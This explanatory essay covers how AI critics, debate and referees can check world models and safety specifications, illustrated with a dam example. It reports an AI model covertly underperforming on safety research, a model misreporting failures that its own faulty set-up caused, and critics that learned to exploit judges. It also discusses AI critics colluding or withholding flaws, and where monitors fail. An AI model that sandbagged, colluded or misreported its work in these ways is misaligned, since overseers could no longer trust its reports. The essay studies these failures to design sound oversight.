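Training achieved very little. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and its probabilities did not reliably improve. The prover hardly changed from its starting model, and its average reward stayed negative or close to zero. In a sample debate, the prover's sub-claims drifted from the claim they were meant to support, while the estimator gave probabilities near 50 per cent at every level.

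Guan and Hou say the agents settled into degenerate strategies, some of which exploit the estimator, and they blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what this kind of training can teach. The measurements fit a simpler explanation, that the models were too weak to play. The prover barely changed, so it cannot have learned much about exploiting the estimator. Guan and Hou say the results do not refute the theory. They kept the debates shallow and did not measure obfuscation, so the experiment shows that the protocol is hard to train but not whether it stops an author from hiding errors.

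Other experiments in 2026 had more success with ordinary debate. *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) found that training against a critic improved answers to competition mathematics problems more than training with a weak judge alone, though this was a single set of runs. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026), longer debates made it harder to fool the judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate beat one-sided advice only if the judge was already capable enough. All three used tasks such as coding, logic and mathematics, where researchers can look up or compute the right answer, so they provide little evidence about errors that nobody can locate.

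### What to require of authors

Without a general solution, a sponsor can restrict what authors may submit, most simply by limiting the model's size. If the referee can check 50 assumptions and wants a 95 per cent chance of catching a single false one, the model may contain at most 52 essential assumptions that no program can check. But a small model has to leave things out, which replaces hidden flaws with omitted variables, or cover them with very cautious limits. Such limits can make the proof fail, as happened when the dam's inflow limit rose to 700. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no justification that is small or robust enough to check.

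Critics can check larger models if the models are modular. Suppose the author divides 1,000 assumptions into 20 modules of 50, each covering one stretch of river, and the critics can compare each module's predictions with measurements. Twenty comparisons identify the faulty module and 50 checks find the flaw, which makes 70 steps instead of 1,000. This works only if someone can test each module separately, and nobody can do that with the two ranges of possible factors of RSA-2048. It also requires more sensors and a safety margin at every boundary between modules. The boundaries need their own review, because Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in verified systems and 11 of them were in the layer connecting the proved code to its surroundings.

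The sponsor can also require the author to show that critics would find a flaw if there were one. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) suggests testing this with planted questions. In the factoring example, the critic multiplies two primes of its own choosing and asks a fresh copy of the author whether the product has a factor in a certain range. The critic knows the answer, so it can expose an author that falsely claims to be able to answer such questions. For a world model, the sponsor could plant a fault and ask a fresh copy of the author to find it. An author that repeatedly fails has no basis for saying that the original model contains no faults.

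The test needs planted faults that the author cannot distinguish from natural ones, and the post gives a cryptographic example in which nobody can efficiently produce suitable questions. Legibility also takes the author a lot of work, and some sound knowledge will never pass the test. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident of something they could not prove to a layperson step by step.

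Critics can also exploit a burden placed on the author. In the competition mathematics experiment, the critic learned to call nearly every solution incomplete or insufficient as a proof, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In the longer version of the debate, the critic learned to approve the solution at first and then attack it in the last turn, when the author could no longer reply. A critic that calls a model illegible should therefore have to support the charge, for example by counting the essential assumptions that nobody can test, and the author should have a chance to answer.

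The strictest rule is to reject any model that critics cannot survey. It protects best against hidden flaws and would give authors a strong reason to write simpler models. But it rejects sound models too, and rejection also has risks. If the referee rejects the dam's AI controller, human operators will continue to run the gate, with no proof that they can keep the water below 50 metres.

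## What if the critics share blind spots or collude?

Several critics are better than one only if some of them report flaws that the others don't. If they share a blind spot, the author and all the critics miss a flaw for the same reason, perhaps because they learned about dams from texts that never mention a second dam upstream. If they collude, the critics notice the flaw but keep quiet because silence benefits them all. The referee receives the same reports in both cases, but needs to add new knowledge to fix a blind spot and change the incentives to stop collusion.

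### How often language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices. Pairs of accurate models shared wrong answers more often than pairs of inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies.

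Two accurate models also agree often simply because both are usually right, so a fair measure has to correct for accuracy. An established one, called error consistency, is

*k* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Agreement here means both models are right or both are wrong, and expected agreement is the rate for two independent models of the same accuracy. Suppose two critics each catch 90 of 100 planted flaws. If they were independent, they would both catch 81 and both miss 1 on average, so the expected agreement is 0.82. If they instead both miss 7, they both catch 87, the observed agreement is 0.94, and *k* is 0.12 / 0.18, or about 0.67.

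*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability each model gives to each option. The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

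Faulty answer keys may explain part of this trend. Goel and colleagues used the MMLU-Pro question set, and *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in it that all 37 tested models got "wrong". The models agreed on some of these because the test was flawed. As models improve, a larger share of their apparent errors will be right answers marked wrong, and good models will agree on those. But faulty keys can't explain the whole trend, because every pair of models on Kim and colleagues' larger leaderboard shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict, including weak models that make many real mistakes.

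Later studies found similar overlap in other subjects. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models all gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 questions about the world's writing systems, so comparing their answers would not have exposed these errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared a wrong answer to a hard science question, each tended to give it consistently, so asking again may not expose the error either. That comparison covered only 46 questions.

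Correlated errors sharply reduce the value of extra opinions. If the errors of *N* equally good estimates correlate at *r*, their average is worth as much as the average of

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors in rough numerical estimates. At that rate, 30 answers are worth 1.65 independent ones, and no number of answers is worth more than 1.7. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents each model's error as a factor common to all the models plus noise of its own, which explains the ceiling. Adding models averages out the noise but leaves the common factor.

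In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.77 on average, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for people. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the human range comes from earlier research on other questions. A surprising event also makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, even if they reason independently.

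### One critic can be enough, if the referee is independent

Averaging models' answers or taking a vote works less well when the models share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) combined 15 models by majority vote and got 84.3 per cent of questions right, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. But at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

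A review based on witnesses can use that minority knowledge, which a vote would discard. If 14 critics accept that the river never exceeds 500 cubic metres a second and the fifteenth produces the upstream dam's operating manual, the referee only has to read the manual. The 98.4 per cent figure overstates what critics could achieve this way, because some of the lone right answers were probably lucky guesses, which a critic could not back with a witness.

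The advantage disappears if the referee is a language model that shares the majority's mistake. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers without an answer key. A judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own and rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. It therefore overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. A referee like this would dismiss reports that reveal something it doesn't know.

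Goel and colleagues found the same bias with nine judges and 39 models. The more a model's mistakes resembled the judge's, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. After controlling for the models' accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge rated 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent.

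Studies cited by Goel and colleagues found that language models favour their own answers when they act as judges. The bias extends to similar models, so a sponsor should avoid using the author's model, or a close relative of it, as the referee.

### Drexler's case against inevitable collusion

A critic can notice a flaw and leave it out without intending to deceive, as the models in Chen and colleagues' tests did when they noticed missing information and answered anyway. Critics may also withhold flaws deliberately. N8 Programs (2026), in *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them*, cites an OpenAI report of GPT-6 Astra covertly underperforming on safety research. If several critics had the same tendency, they could all withhold the same flaw without communicating.

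Some researchers expect highly capable AI systems to collude against the people who use them to check one another. Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that designers can readily prevent this, and restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). The argument starts from six conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

| Easier | Harder | A review that makes it harder |
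|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Ten critics instead of one |
| The plan survives a few defectors | One defector ruins the plan | A single upheld report stops the proof |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims | Critics from several developers earn rewards for flaws in the author's work |
| Free communication | Few, restricted channels | Critics file reports without seeing one another's |
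| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can't observe | Critics keep no memory of earlier reviews |
| Everyone knows all this about the situation | Participants lack this shared knowledge | Critics don't know who else is reviewing |

Drexler's next premise is that designers can create the conditions in the middle column and often have other reasons to do so. Competing systems produce better proposals, varied critics catch more mistakes, and fixed models give more stable results. Drexler concludes that a group of systems can give trustworthy answers even if nobody trusts any of its members.

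The premise about defectors suits critique well, because one honest critic can expose a flaw by producing a witness. If ten critics all see a flaw and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that they all keep quiet is 35 per cent. With 44 critics, it is 1 per cent. But copies of one model with the same documents may all make the same choice. The chance of silence then stays near 90 per cent however many copies there are, so a sponsor should count them as one critic.

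Sceptics reply that systems much more capable than people could cooperate in ways the designers never considered. Such systems might predict one another's choices well enough to coordinate without communicating. Opposed rewards may not prevent this, because an author and a critic competing for points could still share the goal of avoiding replacement by newer models.

Drexler's argument is a good answer to the claim that collusion is inevitable, since one workable design would refute that claim. But a sponsor needs evidence that its own design works, which is harder to get because it's difficult to test systems more capable than the testers. The argument also gives little support to debate, in which two participants communicate freely over many turns. Someone could accept the argument for large, carefully designed groups and still expect two superintelligent debaters to collude.

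Experiments with current models show a different problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained one model as both author and critic with opposed rewards, the critic learned to attack nearly every solution, including correct ones. This suggests that opposed rewards can set even copies of the same model against each other, although the model had no obvious reason to cooperate with itself on mathematics problems.

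Some of Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion make good criticism harder. OpenAI's code reviewer did better with access to a whole repository, but giving every critic the full records also gives them more shared knowledge to coordinate with. Reputations and deposits encourage careful work, but they turn single decisions into repeated ones, which can make collusion easier. For now, a sponsor should probably favour access, because the evidence of shared blind spots is much stronger than the evidence of collusion. The sponsor can still have critics file separately and use rewards that discourage side deals without limiting access.

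### Which differences between critics help

Giving one model several roles mostly changes the style of its criticism. In *Tree-of-Concerns*, five specialised sceptics covered only slightly more known limitations than a single prompt did. In the study of numerical estimates, some runs used different versions of the prompt, but differences between runs explained at most 11 per cent of the variation in errors in six models.

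Using critics from different developers helps a little. On Kim and colleagues' larger leaderboard, sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. But two models of average accuracy that shared neither still agreed about 40 per cent of the time, three times the rate expected by chance. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) found that even a combination of different kinds of neural network did no better than the best single model. A different developer or architecture may change how a critic reasons, but if the developers train on much the same public text, a fact missing from that text will be missing from all their models.

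A sponsor can at least choose critics whose mistakes differ, by testing them on planted flaws. Suppose critic A finds 80 of 100 flaws. Critic B finds 75, including 5 that A missed, and critic C finds 50, including 15 that A missed. A and B together find 85, while A and C find 95, so C is the better partner for A even though it finds fewer flaws than B. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) gives some support to this approach. A program that learned to combine 15 models' estimates tended to give more weight to models with independent errors (a correlation of 0.48), and its weights were almost unrelated to accuracy (−0.08). With only 15 models, the first correlation could still be due to chance.

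Different training data should matter more, because it can contain different facts, but the evidence is indirect. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, and the strong models improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. At the dam, a model trained on an engineering firm's private inspection reports might know about debris that no public text mentions. Giving an ordinary critic those reports to read would be cheaper and supply most of the same facts.

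Solvers, programs that search for values satisfying a set of formulas, don't learn from text and so don't inherit its gaps. They can find contradictions that every language model overlooked. A language model can speed up the search by suggesting where to look, but bad suggestions can't make a sound solver accept a false proof, which leaves little room for collusion. However, a solver can only work out what follows from the documents, not gather new facts about the river, so it will never discover an upstream dam that the world model omits.

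Statistical tests can bring in new facts if they use new data. Comparing the gate's log with the model's predictions gives the same result whatever the critic believes about gates. But a language model may choose the wrong test or misread the result. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment for the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-6 Astra set other models' token budget (the amount of text they could process) so low that 22 per cent of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A critic that makes this kind of mistake would blame the world model for a fault in its own test, so another system or a person should check the set-up.

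Human experts add the most when they know the site. An operator who has waited for the gate to open knows that it takes two hours, even if no one wrote it down. An engineer who reads only the submitted documents has less to add, and may have learned from the same textbooks as the models. Still, in Viger's study of safety cases, people and the language model each raised objections that the other missed.

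Once a sponsor has two or three models that miss different flaws, adding another model is likely to help less than getting the upstream dam's release records, installing a new river gauge or spending a day with the gate's operators.

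## How much should we trust a model that has survived critique?

A critic gives a clean report when it reports no flaw. The more likely the critic was to find a flaw if there was one, the stronger the evidence its clean report provides. We can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much trust a set of clean reports can justify.

### What three clean reports are worth

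Let *p* be the chance, before the review, that the world model or the specification has a serious flaw, and *m* the chance that every critic would miss it. Assume that the referee never upholds a false report, so a sound submission always gets clean reports. Clean reports can then come about in two ways. Either there is a flaw and every critic missed it, which has probability *pm*, or there is no flaw, which has probability 1 − *p*. Therefore

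P(flaw, given clean reports) = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

Suppose the chance *p* that a model has a flaw is 50 per cent before any critique, and three independent critics would each catch the flaw 60 per cent of the time. The chance *m* that all three miss it is then 0.4<sup>3</sup>, or 0.064, so three clean reports reduce the chance of a flaw from 50 to 6 per cent.

Language models' errors overlap too much for that assumption to be safe. Suppose instead that a fifth of flaws are invisible to all the critics, perhaps because nobody gave them any document that mentions the upstream dam, and that each critic catches 60 per cent of the rest. Then *m* is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.064, or about 0.25, and the chance of a flaw after three clean reports is 20 per cent. Adding critics reduces only the 0.064, so the chance never falls below 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17 per cent.

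| Clean reports | Chance of a flaw if none are invisible | Chance of a flaw if a fifth are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 29% | 34% |
| 3 | 6% | 20% |
| 5 | 1% | 17.2% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 16.7% |

A fifth may be optimistic. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had AI auditors read short programs that passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. One auditor caught 10.7 per cent of the defective programs in a single reading and 30 per cent in eight readings. If the readings had been independent, eight would have caught about 60 per cent. After 40 readings by six families of models, the auditors had still raised no objection to 32 of the 110 defective programs. In 25 of those 32 cases, though, two AI raters judged that the written specification did not settle what the program should do, which would explain why the auditors missed the defect.

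A different kind of check can catch errors that more checks of the same kind would still miss. In another of Dong's experiments, a program traced every number in a scientific report back to its source. It flagged all 49 reports with inconsistent numbers, but none of the 25 whose results were wrong in the same way throughout. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25.

The result also depends on how likely a flaw was before the critique. The river model, with 1,000 well-supported assumptions, starts with a 63 per cent chance of containing a false one. If a fifth of flaws are invisible, three clean reports leave a 30 per cent chance of a flaw instead of 20 per cent.

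### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the test is "severe", meaning that a false claim would probably have failed it. Software researchers use a similar idea. *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) describes a program's "testability" as the probability that it fails under test if it contains at least one fault.

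The three critics are a severe test for flaws they can see, since together they would catch 94 per cent of them, but they are no test for flaws they cannot see. The overall figure of 75 per cent combines both kinds, so a referee should record severity separately for each. For example, if the critics had the gate's log but no records from upstream, they severely tested the claim that the gate opens instantly but not the inflow limit.

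Mayo objects to attaching Bayesian probabilities to hypotheses, and severity doesn't depend on *p*, which is often little better than a guess. But the sponsor has to weigh the chance of a flaw against the dam's benefits, and severity doesn't give that chance. The same three clean reports leave a 20 per cent chance of a flaw if *p* was 50 per cent, and 69 per cent if *p* was 90 per cent. The sponsor therefore needs severity to judge the review, and also the probability of a flaw to decide whether to run the dam.

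### What doubt does to a guarantee

Suppose the verifier has proved that the chance of harm is at most *r* if the documents are sound, and that the chance of a flaw is *q*. Harm can happen with sound documents or with flawed ones, so

P(harm) = P(harm, if sound) × (1 − *q*) + P(harm, if flawed) × *q* ≤ *r* + *q*.

If *r* is one in a million and *q* is 6 per cent, the sponsor can claim only that the risk is at most about 6 per cent. A stronger proof that lowered *r* to one in a billion would not noticeably change that figure.

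In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) examined claims that particle colliders could not destroy the Earth, and argued that a risk estimate must account for the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. They distinguish errors in the background theory, the model and the calculation, and thought a one in a thousand chance of error per simple calculation step was not unreasonable. A machine-checked proof nearly eliminates calculation errors but does not address errors in the theory or the model.

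The 6 per cent figure assumes that any flaw leads to harm, which is too pessimistic for flaws like the slow gate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt on Arguments for High Dependability*, therefore cap the probability of failure if the safety claim is wrong. With 99 per cent confidence in a failure probability of one in a billion, and a cap of one in a thousand if that claim is wrong, the overall probability of failure is at most about one in 100,000. This is still 10,000 times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the 1 per cent of doubt.

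If a flawed model would lead to a flood at the dam in at most one year in a hundred, a 6 per cent chance that the model is flawed adds only 0.06 percentage points at most to the yearly risk of a flood. But somebody has to justify the one-in-a-hundred figure without relying on the model in doubt. Past experience is a reason for caution. Bishop and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly safety assessments can go wrong, and Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says the expensive analyses used to support claims of extreme safety are "so often wrong".

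High confidence is also hard to reach when an argument has many parts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines a fragment of a safety case with seven necessary components. Reaching 95 per cent confidence in the whole fragment requires about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component.

### Estimating what the critics missed

A sponsor can estimate the critics' detection rate by planting flaws. If the critics together find 15 of 20 planted flaws, their rate is about 75 per cent. If they also find 12 natural flaws, the documents probably had about 16 (12 / 0.75), so about 4 remain. But with only 20 planted flaws, the true rate could easily be between 50 and 90 per cent, which would leave between 1 and 12 natural flaws undetected.

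The sponsor should score the critics as a group. If the critics tend to miss the same flaws, multiplying their separate miss rates underestimates the chance that they all miss a flaw, and the documents look safer than they are. The documents also look too safe when an AI system trained on the same text as the critics plants the flaws, because it will tend to plant the kinds they look for and their detection rate will come out too high. Nobody can plant a kind of flaw that nobody has thought of, so planting flaws cannot measure the invisible share of flaws.

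Capture-recapture needs no planted flaws. Biologists use it to count animals, by marking the ones they catch, releasing them, and seeing how many marked animals turn up in the next catch. Suppose critic A finds 12 flaws and critic B finds 10, with 6 in common. A found 6 of B's 10 flaws, which suggests that A finds about 60 per cent of all flaws. A's 12 flaws would then be 60 per cent of the total, so

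estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

The critics found 16 different flaws between them, so about 4 remain unseen.

Shared blind spots make this estimate too low. If the documents contain ten more flaws that neither critic can see, the overlap stays the same and the formula still gives 20, but 14 flaws remain. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they compare lists of patients to count cases of a disease. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that two sources tend to overlap when the doctors who code hospital cases also report cases to the other register, which leads to undercounting. It recommends using at least three sources, because dependence between sources can't be detected with only two.

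Negative correlation has the opposite effect. If A specialises in sensors and B in rivers, they might find only three of the same flaws, and the estimate would rise to 40. A sponsor who picks critics for their different strengths should therefore expect some overestimates, which are safer than underestimates.

Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested the method on eight requirements documents, which are similar to safety specifications. Software professionals at NASA had inspected the documents, each of which had 15 to 29 known defects. The method generally underestimated the number of defects, and Briand and colleagues considered every version of it too inaccurate to use with fewer than four inspectors. With three inspectors, the version they came to recommend, which allows some defects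 to be harder to find than others, typically gave an estimate that was 27 per cent too low.

Dong's figures suggest that the method can work well when the critics are of very different kinds. Of 140 faulty pieces of data, a checking program flagged 92 and an AI auditor flagged 65, with 45 flagged by both. The formula gives an estimated total of 133, close to the true 140. With two copies of one language model as the critics, the estimate would probably fall much further below the true total.

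Once a system is in use, a sponsor can estimate the chance of meeting a new problem instead of counting flaws. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) estimates this chance by dividing the number of defects that users have reported exactly once by the total number of reports. Suppose the dam's monitor logs 200 occasions on which the river or the gate departed from the model, and four causes each appear only once. The chance that the next departure has a new cause is then about 4 in 200, or 2 per cent.

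Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call this an upper bound, but that is true only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true value in just 53 per cent of samples. The estimate also weights problems by how often they occur, which suits a word processor better than a dam. For a dam, the departure that matters most may occur once in a century.

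### When critics find many flaws

When critics find 16 flaws in a model and the author repairs them all, it is unclear whether we should trust the model more. The repairs remove 16 ways to fail, but finding that many flaws also suggests that the author was careless. Briand and colleagues discuss the same ambiguity in software inspections, where an unusually high count can indicate a poor document and an unusually low count can indicate a poor inspection.

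If critics catch a share *d* of all flaws and have found *F* of them, roughly *F*(1 − *d*) / *d* remain. At a detection rate of 80 per cent, 16 discoveries leave about 4 flaws, and 2 discoveries leave about half a flaw on average. At 20 per cent, the same 2 discoveries leave about 8. A short list from weak critics can therefore leave more flaws undetected than a long list from strong critics, so the sponsor needs to estimate *d*, by planting flaws or some other method, to know which case applies.

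The number of flaws critics find is no evidence of how many remain if the author's average number of flaws is already known and flaws arise and are caught independently of one another. In that case, finding more than usual is just luck. In practice the author's average is unknown, and a long list of flaws is evidence that it is high, so confidence in the model falls. Confidence can rise if the sponsor was mainly unsure about the critics' ability, since a long list also shows that they can find flaws.

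Repairs can add flaws, so only clean reports on the repaired documents count. If the same critics find 12 flaws in the first round, 5 in the second and none in the third, they may only have run out of flaws they can see. An author trained on their rulings may also learn to write documents that pass, in which case the remaining flaws will increasingly be ones these critics can't see. Using new critics in the last round, with different tools and records, would give the sponsor a better idea of whether the flaws are gone or the earlier critics were missing them.

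### Claiming only what the evidence supports

Nobody can supply exact values for the prior chance of a flaw or the share of flaws that are invisible, but conservative Bayesian inference does not need them. An assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can support, then uses the most pessimistic probabilities consistent with those beliefs.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed the method in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (2011), with the licensing of the British nuclear reactor Sizewell B in mind. The designers wanted to claim that the reactor's protection software would fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. Regulators accepted a claim of one in 1,000, partly because a simpler hardware system stood behind the software. Part of the reasoning seemed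 to be that fairly high confidence in the stronger claim made the weaker one safe to treat as true.

Suppose an expert is 99 per cent confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, but says nothing about how often it fails if that claim is wrong. In the worst case, the system always fails if the claim is wrong, so the chance of failure on the next demand is 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01, or about 1 per cent. To justify a chance of failure of one in 1,000, the expert would need slightly more than 99.9 per cent confidence in the original claim.

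Operating without failure improves the bound because it rules out a system that always fails. In an example from the 2024 paper, Bishop and colleagues start with 80 per cent confidence in a failure rate of one in 100,000. After 1,000 demands without an accident, the bound falls to about one in 10,000. The worst remaining possibility is then a failure rate of around one in 1,000, which is high enough to matter but low enough that the system could have met those demands without an accident.

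The dam's controller acts 1,000 times in six weeks, but quiet weeks hardly test the assumptions about floods. If the relevant demand is a major flood and one comes every ten years, 1,000 demands take 10,000 years. Floods may also cluster in wet years, in which case the demands are not independent. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, caution that even small departures from independence can significantly affect the result. They also stress that an assumption may be cautious for one claim but not for another, so the assessor must work out the worst case separately for each claim.

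The same approach works for critique. The chance of a flaw after clean reports rises with *p* and the invisible share, and falls as the critics' catch rate rises, so the worst case combines the upper limits on the first two with the lower limit on the third. A sponsor who can defend a prior of at most 50 per cent, an invisible share of at most a fifth and a catch rate of at least 60 per cent for visible flaws may claim that the chance of a flaw is at most 20 per cent. If the evidence supports only an invisible share of at most two-fifths, the sponsor may claim only that the chance is at most 30 per cent. Either figure is more useful to a regulator than a statement that the model passed review.

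### The regress objection

Dalrymple and colleagues reject red-teaming as grounds for a guarantee because testers can miss serious failures. Critics can also miss serious flaws. If failing to find bad behaviour cannot show that an AI system is safe, it is hard to see how failing to find false assumptions can show that its world model is right. A second panel of critics could check the first, but someone would then have to check the second. Ord and colleagues accept a similar regress, since fully allowing for the possibility that an argument is flawed requires a further argument.

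The objection is right that critique cannot complete the guarantee. The result is a probability that depends partly on judgement, and sponsors should not describe it as a proof of safety. Every other way of establishing that a system is safe has the same limit, so the useful comparison is between searching the documents for flaws and searching the system's behaviour for them.

One advantage of the documents is that critics have only a short list of assumptions to examine, because the proof already covers every pattern of inflow the model allows. The critics' work can also be reused. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that once good specifications exist, checking each new AI system against them should be much less work than repeating a full set of tests. A river model that critics have studied for years could likewise serve many controllers, though a flaw they all missed would undermine the proof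 for every one of them. The argument from a short list is convincing for assumptions that the author wrote down, but weak for omitted variables such as the debris and the upstream dam, which were never on the list.

Over-approximation helps by making some flaws harmless. The repaired dam has 28 centimetres to spare. If the true maximum inflow is 530 cubic metres a second instead of 500, the peak rises to about 49.80 metres and the dam is still safe. If it is 600, the river brings in more than the partly screened gate can release, and the level passes 50 metres in about nine hours. Margin makes a flaw less likely to be serious, but only when the flaw is a limited error in a quantity the model already includes, so the spare 28 centimetres in the reservoir does not protect the village.

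Runtime monitoring, which checks the model's assumptions while the system operates, is the best response because it does not depend on anyone having foreseen the cause. At the dam, a gauge reading of 700 cubic metres a second shows that the model's inflow limit is wrong, even if no critic has heard of the upstream dam. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the system also needs a backup that can bring it to a safe state, since switching off a self-driving car's controller in traffic would itself be dangerous. In their driving example, the backup relies on weaker assumptions about the world and enforces a smaller set of essential safety rules.

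The backup also has to act in time. With 700 cubic metres a second coming in and 550 going out, the reservoir rises 5.4 centimetres an hour and uses up its 28 centimetres in about five hours. An emergency spillway that opens within two hours would work if it is large enough and does not share the gate's power supply. A monitor at a DNA synthesis laboratory might not have that much time, because a pathogen could spread before anyone measured the harm.

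If the monitor and backup prevent harm in a share *c* of cases where the documents are flawed, the bound on total risk becomes *r* + *q*(1 − *c*). With a 20 per cent chance of a flaw and *c* at 90 per cent, the bound falls from 20 to about 2 per cent. But the sponsor has to measure *c* on flaws that critics tend to miss. The monitor may miss the same flaws, because engineers who left a variable out of the model are unlikely to have installed a sensor for it.

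Monitoring of this kind helps least when the specification is flawed. A sudden release of water that floods the village matches every prediction in the model, so a monitor that looks for departures from the model would not raise an alarm. The villagers would be the first to detect the flaw, and they need a phone number for someone who can close the gate.
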